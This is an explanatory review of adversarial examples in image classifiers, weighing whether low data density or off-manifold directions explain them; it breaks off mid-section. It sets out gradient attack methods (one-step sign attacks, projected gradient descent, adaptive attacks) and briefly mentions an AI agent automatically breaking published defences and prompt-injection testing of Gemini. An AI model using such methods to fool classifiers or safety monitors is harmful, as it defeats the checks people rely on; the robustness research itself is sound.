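# Adversarial examples and the density of the data manifold: why unlikely inputs are a hazard for learned systems

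## How a learned system meets inputs it has rarely seen

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The standard case in this field is an image classifier, a function that takes in a picture and puts out a label. Training adjusts the function's many numbers, called parameters, until the labels are right for most of a large collection of labelled pictures. The resulting classifier usually works well on new pictures of the same kind, but it can fail badly on pictures of a different kind and on ordinary pictures that somebody has altered very slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made the network give a wrong label.

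Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. One old explanation is that these inputs are improbable, and that training doesn't determine how the system responds to them because the training data contain few or no similar examples. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "improbable" is intended.

### Distributions, density and the data manifold

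The data distribution is the probability distribution that produces the training inputs and, ideally, the inputs in later use. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the data distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over that space.

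Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. The probability of a region (its mass) is the density summed over the region's volume. The two can rank regions in opposite orders. Suppose region A has density 1,000 and volume 0.0001, while region B has density 1 and volume 0.5. Density is a thousand times higher in A, but A's probability is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, so an input lands in B five times as often. In thousands of dimensions, volumes differ far more than this. Halving the side of a cube in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by a number 925 digits long. Because of such differences, nearly all samples can fall in a region (the typical set) where density is not at its highest. Researchers are not always strict about the distinction between density and probability. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), introduces density as the closeness of samples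 to one another, and several results it collects concern how crowded the training samples are.

Most points in the space are not pictures of anything. Choosing each of the 3,072 values at random produces coloured static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a thin, low-dimensional set in this space, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to specify an image's position on it. For example, a well-known test collection contains 698 pictures of the same sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two variables) and the lighting (one) vary, so the intrinsic dimension should be three.

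Researchers don't know the intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs in advance, so they estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. Using a method of this kind, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that the photograph collection ImageNet has 26 to 43 dimensions, although each image has 150,528 values, and that CIFAR-10 has 13 to 26. To check the method, they ran it on artificial images with ten free variables, and the estimate settled near ten.

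These figures are probably too low. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, made artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. The neighbour method estimated 34 to 40, and their own method 98 to 100. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, their estimates ran from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The neighbour method gave about 13 or 14 for the whole collection. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to images of the digit 1 alone and got estimates from about 8 to about 85. A single manifold may also be too simple a model. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image collections fall into disconnected pieces with different dimensions.

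Pope and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis controversial. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the studies it reviews all place the intrinsic dimension of images orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. That is easily true for ImageNet, but for handwritten digits the figure is 152 dimensions for 784 pixels, or about a fifth.

An off-manifold input lies away from the data manifold. An out-of-distribution input is one the data distribution would rarely or never produce. Some inputs are both, but a sharp, natural photograph of a flamingo in a snowdrift may well lie on the manifold and still be very rare. Whether an input is out-of-distribution also depends on which distribution is meant. A chest X-ray is out-of-distribution for a classifier of street scenes but routine for one in a hospital.

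### Generative models and likelihood

Since nobody can write down the data distribution for photographs, researchers fit a model to it. A generative model, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it, learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones that appear to come from the same distribution. The likelihood of an input is the probability or density that such a model assigns to it. Four families of model matter here, and *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) compares how they arrive at that number:

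- An autoregressive model predicts each value of the input from the values before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is the exact likelihood.
- A variational autoencoder builds the input from a set of hidden variables, and gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.
- A normalising flow turns simple random noise into data through reversible steps, which again makes the likelihood exact.
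- A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it little by little.

Diffusion models, like variational autoencoders, train on a lower bound on the likelihood (*Generative Models*, 2026), so the likelihood reported for a diffusion model is often a bound or an estimate.

Image likelihoods are extremely small numbers, and they shrink as images grow. Papers therefore report bits per dimension, which *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) defines as

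bits per dimension = average of −log₂ P(x) / d,

where P(x) is the probability of image x under the model and d is the number of values in the image. Lower is better. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reads the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. Without compression a colour value takes 8 bits. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, reached 2.50 on CIFAR-10, and 2.59 to 3.01 on ImageNet at three different resolutions.

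At 2.50 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes 7,680 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10^2312. Even ordinary photographs are extremely improbable, so the probability of one exact input cannot show by itself whether the input is unusual. Judging that requires comparing it with other inputs or using the probability of a whole region.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model of continuous density can achieve an arbitrarily high score by concentrating density on those isolated values. Shen and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every value.

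### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give the usual formal definition in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y and the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small, in practice no larger than a set limit ε. The distance is measured with a norm, such as the max norm L∞, which takes the largest change to any single value, or L2, which is straight-line distance. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is the max norm with ε = 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The limit is a proxy for the real requirement, that a person would still give x′ the label y.

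Attackers find such inputs by running the machinery of training in another direction. Training uses a loss L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. It computes how the loss changes with each parameter (the gradient) and moves the parameters so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the input so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step:

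x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Every pixel changes by the same amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%.

Later studies mostly use the many-step version, projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point within ε of x, took a small step in the direction above, moved the result back within the limit if it had gone outside, and repeated. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for individual test images, the final losses were all similar. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

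Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no change within the limit produces an error. Nobody can search every possible change, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they have tried. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training, in which the training set includes attacked inputs with their correct labels, improves robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

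Many defences have looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them with attacks they considered adaptive. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about attacks on Google's language model, makes the same criticism of tests that use fixed attacks, because a real attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) casts doubt on Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In it, an AI agent broke 9 of 51 defences from real research code and 18 of 24 in a set of cleaner exercises, and later models would very likely do better.

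### Why training leaves unlikely inputs loosely constrained

Standard training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the data distribution as small as possible. Divide the space of inputs into regions, and the average becomes a weighted sum:

average loss = sum over regions of (probability of the region) × (average loss inside it).

Expected loss weights each region of inputs by its probability. The error rate does too, so a region of probability p adds at most p to it, even if the classifier is wrong on every input in the region.

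If p is one in a million and the training set has 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the chance that no training example falls in the region is (1 − 0.000001)^50,000, or about 95%. If none does, two classifiers that behave identically outside the region have the same training loss, even if they behave in opposite ways inside it. A separate test set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of missing the region, so testing probably won't tell them apart either. If people then use the classifier a billion times in a product, about 1,000 of their inputs will fall in the region.

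The ceiling of p applies to each region separately, and there may be many regions. Ten thousand regions of this size together contain 1% of all inputs, and a training set of 50,000 examples would on average include examples from fewer than 500 of them.

A classifier can still handle rare inputs correctly. It uses the same parameters across the whole input space, so what it learns from common inputs carries over to rare ones, often usefully. But Szegedy and colleagues showed experimentally that inputs very close to a training example can get a different label from the example, contrary to what people had assumed.

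Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it by gradient steps until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still looked like static to a person, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Some of the variation in the generated images must come from the starting points, since random static varies in every direction. Still, the network gives confident labels to a vast range of inputs that the data distribution would never produce, and standard training has no term that discourages this.

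### Chance, a changed environment and selection

An unlikely input can reach a system by chance, as the 1,000 cases in a billion uses do. These inputs do cause failures, but at a rate of at most p, which is one in a million here. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does.

A system can also meet rare inputs because its environment has changed. For example, a driving system might be trained on pictures from a dry country, where snow on the road makes up one input in a million. If the system is moved north, snow may make up one input in a hundred. Snow's probability in training has not changed, but the rate of failures depends on its probability in use, which is now ten thousand times higher. A billion uses would include ten million with snow, and a test set from the dry country would not reveal the increase. Xiong and colleagues treat stability under such changes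 as a separate meaning of "robustness" and leave it out of their survey. The distinction matters less for the mass argument, because under both meanings the inputs in use no longer follow the distribution that weighted the training loss.

The remaining route is selection, in which a person or procedure searches for the input. Szegedy and colleagues compared such a search with random noise. On a small digit-classification network with two hidden layers, chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused errors on 100% of the images. Random noise caused errors on 0% at size 0.1, nearly twice as large, and on 5% at size 0.3. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

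Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap between random and chosen changes with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum, while changes whose signs match the weights all move it in the same direction. With 3,072 values and weights of equal size, a chosen change moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size per value. When they trained a digit-recognition network on randomly perturbed images, its error rate under the one-step attack was 86% to 90%, about the same as the 89.4% of a network trained on unmodified images. Training on attacked images lowered the rate to 17.9%.

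Rarity offers little protection when a search selects the inputs. A region is rare if random draws from the data distribution seldom land in it, but that probability hardly matters to a search that can follow the gradient. Its success depends on whether a failure exists within reach and how much effort it takes to find.

A search can exploit a learned model's errors even without hostile intent or access to gradients. Suppose a program generates a million candidates from the ordinary distribution and keeps the one the model scores highest, and the model wrongly gives its highest scores to inputs in a region of probability one in a million. The chance that at least one candidate falls in that region is about 63%, and whenever this happens, the program picks a candidate from it. The error therefore affects most runs of the search, although it would occur only once in a million ordinary uses.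 Planners that search a learned model of the world for the best course of action can exploit its errors in much the same way.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether low density explains adversarial examples. The mass argument shows only that training constrains behaviour loosely where inputs are unlikely, not that adversarial examples are found there. Xiong and colleagues list several studies that found them mostly in low-density regions. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake at points of low probability. However, they gave the linearity of the models as the main cause of adversarial examples, and their calculation does not involve density. Xiong and colleagues also review proofs that, for certain high-dimensional distributions, any classifier with some errors must have errors close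 to most inputs, however well it is trained.

The other dispute is a practical one about whether to penalise implausible test cases. Engineers often use an optimiser to search for inputs that make a system fail, but an unconstrained search may return situations that would never occur. One remedy is a plausibility penalty, which lowers the score of test cases to which a generative model assigns low probability. If the system will meet unlikely inputs only by chance, the mass argument supports the penalty, because a failure of negligible probability adds a negligible amount to the failure rate. If an attacker or an optimiser will choose the inputs, or if the environment will change, the penalty may hide failures that the system will later encounter. The penalty also requires a measure of plausibility, and it is a separate question whether a generative model's likelihood can provide one.

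## The view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction from a photograph leads away from all other photographs. An attacker who can move an image a short distance in any direction therefore tends to reach inputs where training has not constrained the classifier's behaviour. Researchers who explain adversarial examples this way agree on this, but they disagree about why the classifier mislabels inputs so close to the data.

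### Low-probability pockets

Networks that do well on new images can still have adversarial examples next to every image. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, but also "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A set is dense in this sense, which is unrelated to probability density, if every point has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. There is a rational number between any two different numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational.

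Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier. It labels a number "plus" if the number is positive and irrational or negative and rational, and "minus" otherwise. If the right label is the number's sign, this rule is correct on a random number with probability 1, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. Errors can therefore be improbable and still lie close to every input. They objected that nobody had explained why a network would learn such a strange rule or how the pockets would form.

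The analogy also cannot be literally true. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if the correct label has the highest score at one image, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that image. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why this ball is so small.

Recent measurements are also evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the nearest point to each on the decision boundary, the surface where a network's label changes. They then searched for the nearest boundary point in a direction at right angles to the first direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary was usually also close in random directions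 between those 50. The network therefore starts to assign wrong labels near an ordinary image across a large, continuous range of directions.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed a mechanism that works even if the decision boundary is flat. The boundary has to separate the classes only where there are data. It also extends beyond the data, where it may lie very close to them.

In a simple example, class A is centred at (−1, 0) and class B at (1, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the second only 0.001, so the data lie almost on a line.

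1. An upright boundary, where the first coordinate x₁ is zero, is at distance 1 from each centre. It mislabels about 3 inputs in 100,000.
2. Tilt the boundary by an angle θ about the origin. The label now depends on the sign of x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, and each centre is at distance cos θ from the boundary.
3. At θ = 89° this has the same sign as x₁ + 57.3 x₂. Since x₂ is typically about 0.001, the second term is typically about 0.06, which is seldom enough to overturn a first term near 1. The error rate rises to about 5 in 100,000, and a test set of 10,000 would not reveal the difference.
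4. The distance from each centre to the boundary is now cos 89°, or 0.0175. A slightly longer step from the centre of B, almost all of it along the second coordinate, changes the label to A.

The step is less than 1% of the distance between the two centres, but it covers about 17 standard deviations along the second coordinate and ends where the density is about 10^66 times lower than at the starting point. This adversarial example is off-manifold and extremely unlikely, and a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy misclassifies it.

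If the boundary passes midway between the class centres, its distance from either centre is half the distance between them multiplied by the cosine of the tilt. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance of the data along one axis is a millionth of the variance along the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the data do not vary at all along an axis, any tilt short of 90° changes no labels.

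This establishes that a boundary can tilt without reducing test accuracy, but it doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training set. They trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small). With the strongest penalty, the classifier's direction was about 4° from the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. With the weakest, it was about 83° away, and changes that looked like faint noise fooled it. Test accuracy was highest at intermediate strengths, so the most tilted classifiers were also somewhat worse on ordinary digits. Tilting need not reduce accuracy much, though. After a preprocessing step that magnifies the directions in which the data hardly vary, a classifier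 with a test error of 1.5% changed its label under perturbations of about 10^−18.

Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that deep networks have a curved version of the same problem. An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues makes it unlikely that overfitting alone is the explanation. They split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained networks on each half. Changes computed to fool a network trained on one half, scaled to an average of 0.1 per pixel, caused 43% errors in a network of the same design trained on the other half, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. If each network had only fitted the accidents of its own data, the two should not share so many mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this point with an analogy to software, where a hastily written program may well have bugs that no test covers, but different hasty programs would probably not have the same bug.

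### Codimension

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasizes the number of directions that lead off the manifold. This number is the manifold's codimension, the dimension of the surrounding space minus the manifold's own. If CIFAR-10 images occupy 26 dimensions, the upper end of Pope and colleagues' estimate, their codimension is 3,046.

To withstand every change of size up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space, however few the manifold has. Training and test images both come from the manifold, so a classifier can label all of them correctly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

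Adversarial training covers part of the tube, because it rewards the correct label within a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of training images, the share of the tube inside these balls goes to zero as the codimension grows. In many dimensions nearly all of a tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. A point out there falls inside a training image's ball only if it sits almost directly above that image. At a codimension of 3,000, half the volume of a tube around a flat manifold is so far out that the training image must lie within about 2% of ε sideways. Their upper bound on the covered share shrinks in proportion to

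(1 / codimension)^(k/2),

where k is the dimension of the manifold. Quadrupling the codimension therefore divides the bound by 2^k, or about a million for a 20-dimensional manifold.

They tested the argument on artificial data, where they could raise the codimension without changing the data. One set consisted of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of more and more dimensions. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the dimensions increased. Most of the adversarial perturbations also pointed away from the circles. The share within 10° of perpendicular to the circle was 88% in codimension 1, 97% in codimension 10, 96% in codimension 100 and 93% in codimension 500.

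A random direction would pass the same test 11% of the time in the plane and 41% of the time in codimension 10, so the attacks clearly favoured perpendicular directions in those cases. This is partly to be expected, since the perpendicular directions include the shortest path to the other circle. But 92% of random directions would pass in codimension 100, and more than 99.9% in codimension 500. The high-dimensional results fit the codimension argument, which requires only that most directions lead off the manifold, and they are not evidence that networks are especially weak in those directions.

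The second artificial set consisted of two parallel square planes a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points whose balls of radius 1 covered both planes. Adversarial training with ε = 1 still left adversarial examples at distances below 1, and they became easier to find as the codimension rose. Using 6,498 training points reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors with the original 450 points.

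The space around the data was equally empty for both methods, so emptiness alone doesn't explain the contrast between them. It leaves room for errors, but whether they occur depends on how a method extends its labels into the empty space. A nearest-neighbour rule extends them straight outwards from the manifold, which happens to be correct. On handwritten digits it kept 78% accuracy against attacks that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. However, those attacks targeted the network, and an attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule did fool it.

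The evidence from more realistic images is mixed. Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which added tens of thousands of dimensions but no new content. The classifier's error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool it were just as visible as before. However, their classifier was linear, and they had added slight noise to every pixel, so the enlarged data were not strictly thin. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports the opposite, that input dimension affects both ordinary attacks and attacks that aim for a chosen label. Artificial data have not settled the question either. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) drew a rival conclusion from concentric spheres.

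### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers an explanation of how training a deep network brings the decision boundary so near the data, which codimension and tilting leave largely unexplained. Suppose the image manifold is a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with pictures of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues hold that the boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, rather than winding between the two kinds of picture as a vertical wall, as one might expect. Shallow dimples take the boundary just below the cats and just above the guacamole, so each cat is a tiny vertical step from a vast region that the network labels guacamole.

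They divide training into a fast clinging phase and a slower dimpling phase. The boundary starts in a random position, perhaps well above the sheet. During clinging, training pushes it down wherever it mislabels an example and leaves it alone elsewhere, so most pushes bring it closer to the sheet. During dimpling, the boundary bends around individual groups of examples. If the network's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough, and the task is easier to learn. The same steepness means that a very small vertical step changes the label. The direction of that step would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, because a step at right angles to the sheet contains nothing that resembles guacamole.

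Shamir and colleagues could watch the boundary move this way in small networks with two or three input dimensions, but for CIFAR-10 they could only measure its average distance from the test images. That distance fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already small at the start.

For their experiments on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Small changes to those numbers gave them k on-manifold directions at each image. They measured how many times longer an adversarial change is than its on-manifold part. They also measured how far an attack must go when restricted to on-manifold directions, or to off-manifold ones, compared with an unrestricted attack.

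| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values / on-manifold directions | 784 / 16 | 3,072 / 128 | 150,528 / 3,584 |
| Length ÷ on-manifold part, random change | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length ÷ on-manifold part, adversarial change | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed, on-manifold attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Distance needed, off-manifold attack | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

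An attack is thus almost as effective when it avoids the on-manifold directions, but much weaker when it is restricted to them. The on-manifold changes were also visually meaningful, such as shorter wings on a plane that the attack was turning into a bird. These results are good evidence that, in practice, an attack will end up off the manifold.

It is weaker evidence for dimples. The model claims that networks develop steep gradients roughly perpendicular to the manifold, which should make adversarial changes more perpendicular than random ones. This was true only on CIFAR-10. On the digits and ImageNet, adversarial changes had a larger on-manifold part than random changes would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that digits are an exception because a linear classifier can already handle them, but that does not explain the ImageNet result. The distances add little evidence because they follow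 from the same ratios if the network is roughly linear near the image. A network equally sensitive in all directions would produce much the same table because of codimension alone.

The approximation is also rough. The average distance between an image and its rebuilt version was 2.1 for digits, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while unrestricted attacks needed changes of only about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. The image was therefore much further from the approximate manifold than the adversarial example was from the image. (The mean squared errors that Shamir and colleagues also list imply smaller gaps, but still larger than the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

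Paiton and colleagues' measurements also fit the model poorly. A nearly flat sheet beneath an image is close in one perpendicular direction, and nine flat sheets, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10, would account for nine such directions, but Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close in 50. Shamir and colleagues also expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples and bend the boundary more sharply, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that it makes the boundary flatter. Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same adversarial changes fool different networks, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will turn out to be the reason.

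More recent support comes from a study of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP represents each picture as a list of numbers, and according to *GeoDetect* (2026), adversarial changes shift this list in directions that are rare for ordinary pictures. This preference for off-manifold directions appears in CLIP's internal representation, not in the pixels.

### The size of the set a network accepts

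Salvatore and colleagues turn the question round. They ask how large a set of inputs a network assigns to a given class, and whether the size of that set explains why some member of it is always near. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

the set of all images x to which the network gives class c with a probability above 0.9. Their samples from it are the images they made by adjusting random static in gradient steps, resetting any pixel value that left the permitted range.

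They measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which this quotient exceeds μ is μ^(−d), so the observed quotients give an estimate of d. With too few samples the estimate is too low, and Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

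The figures of about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 10 for photographs of a single class are participation ratios. The neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, the set measured was pictures with a match score of at least 0.6 against a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Its participation ratio was over 135,000, and the ratio was just as high when a string of random letters replaced the phrase. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against such phrases, so the set measured for CLIP seems to contain no ordinary photographs.

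Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to vulnerability through a toy model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred at a random point of a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and derive the average squared distance from another random point to it:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, and each of the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid lacks contributes that amount. The second term is the distance left over in the dimensions that it has. With D = 3,072, a low-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 500. For a full-dimensional one with radii between 6 and 30, they give about 50. The formula itself yields about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, and an exact calculation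 agrees with 50.

The toy model shows that a set of higher dimension can be much closer to a random point than one of lower dimension. Its distances are still larger than those in real attacks, since a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of only about 3.

A comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 models with different levels of robust accuracy tested the idea on trained networks. More robust models had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random static. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern. Even the most robust models had participation ratios of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for photographs. A few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, yielded samples in which a person could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer. Dimension and robustness were related in the same way among ImageNet models.

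These results are correlational, because the study did not test whether lowering the dimension alone makes a model more robust. Robust models mostly get their robustness from adversarial training, which could lower the dimension as a side effect.

The sampling method would also produce some correlation between dimension, distance and robustness, whatever the true shape of the set. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to an image of static before it assigns the image to any class, so its samples remain almost identical to the static they began as. A million images of pure static, about as many as Salvatore and colleagues sampled, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so their figure of 3,060 may reflect the starting points more than the shape of the set. A robust network requires larger changes, which move the samples away from the static and lower the ratio.

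The comparison with people is also uneven. A photograph of a cat with a little static over it still looks like a cat, so the set of images that people accept as cats also extends in all 3,072 directions. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a collection, which is a much smaller set. High dimension also doesn't guarantee large volume, because a full-dimensional set can be very thin. Even so, practically any image of static is a short distance from inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to any chosen class.

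Salvatore and colleagues do not think low density fully explains adversarial examples. They point out that other researchers have found adversarial examples on the manifold, and they argue that a very large accepted set would be close to every input, whether or not that input lies on the manifold.

### Predictions

If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, a good generative model should assign them lower likelihood than the images they came from, as the paper on the PixelDefend defence reported. Attacks that stay on the manifold should fail or need much larger changes, provided the classifier is accurate there. Moving an adversarial example back to the manifold should restore its correct label, even if the attacker knows about this step. Adding input dimensions in which the data does not vary should make a network easier to fool.

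A direct test of Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis would be to train a network in a way that shrinks its perceptual manifolds, without showing it any attacked images, and then measure its robust accuracy. It would also help to repeat their measurements from starting points other than static.

Random noise moves an image off the manifold as surely as an attack does, because most directions lead off it, yet networks cope well with noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Being off the manifold is therefore not enough to cause an error. If low density causes the errors, adversarial examples should be less likely than images with the same amount of random noise. Checking this is a stricter test than comparing adversarial examples with clean images.

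## The view that low density is not the cause

Some researchers who reject low density as the cause of adversarial examples argue that in high-dimensional input spaces, even a tiny error rate puts an error close to almost every input, however dense the data are there. Others look for the cause in what the classifier has learned. They ask which directions in input space its output depends on and why training made it depend on them.

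### Errors on the data manifold

Nobody knows the density of photographs, so Gilmer and colleagues built a task in which the density is known exactly. Each data point comes from one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Both spheres are equally likely, and the point's label is the sphere it came from. The spheres are the data manifold, and all points on the same sphere have the same density.

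A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack using a version of projected gradient descent that rescales the point after every step, to keep it on its sphere, still found errors. On the inner sphere, the errors were on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

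These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, where the density is as high as anywhere else on the sphere. The error rate is probably below one in 10 million, so their total probability is still tiny. The argument from probability mass therefore applies to the spheres unchanged, but the experiment rules out the narrower claim that adversarial examples occur only where density is low.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, then approximately

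average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the probability below it. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. The limit holds for every classifier, whatever its design.

Errors that cover a given share of a sphere are furthest from most points when they form one round cap. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches 11.5° from its centre, and most of the sphere is far from it. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share reaches 84° from its centre, nearly to the equator. Almost all of the surface lies within 8° of the equator, so almost every point is close to the cap.

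Sixty networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed. One of the designs shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

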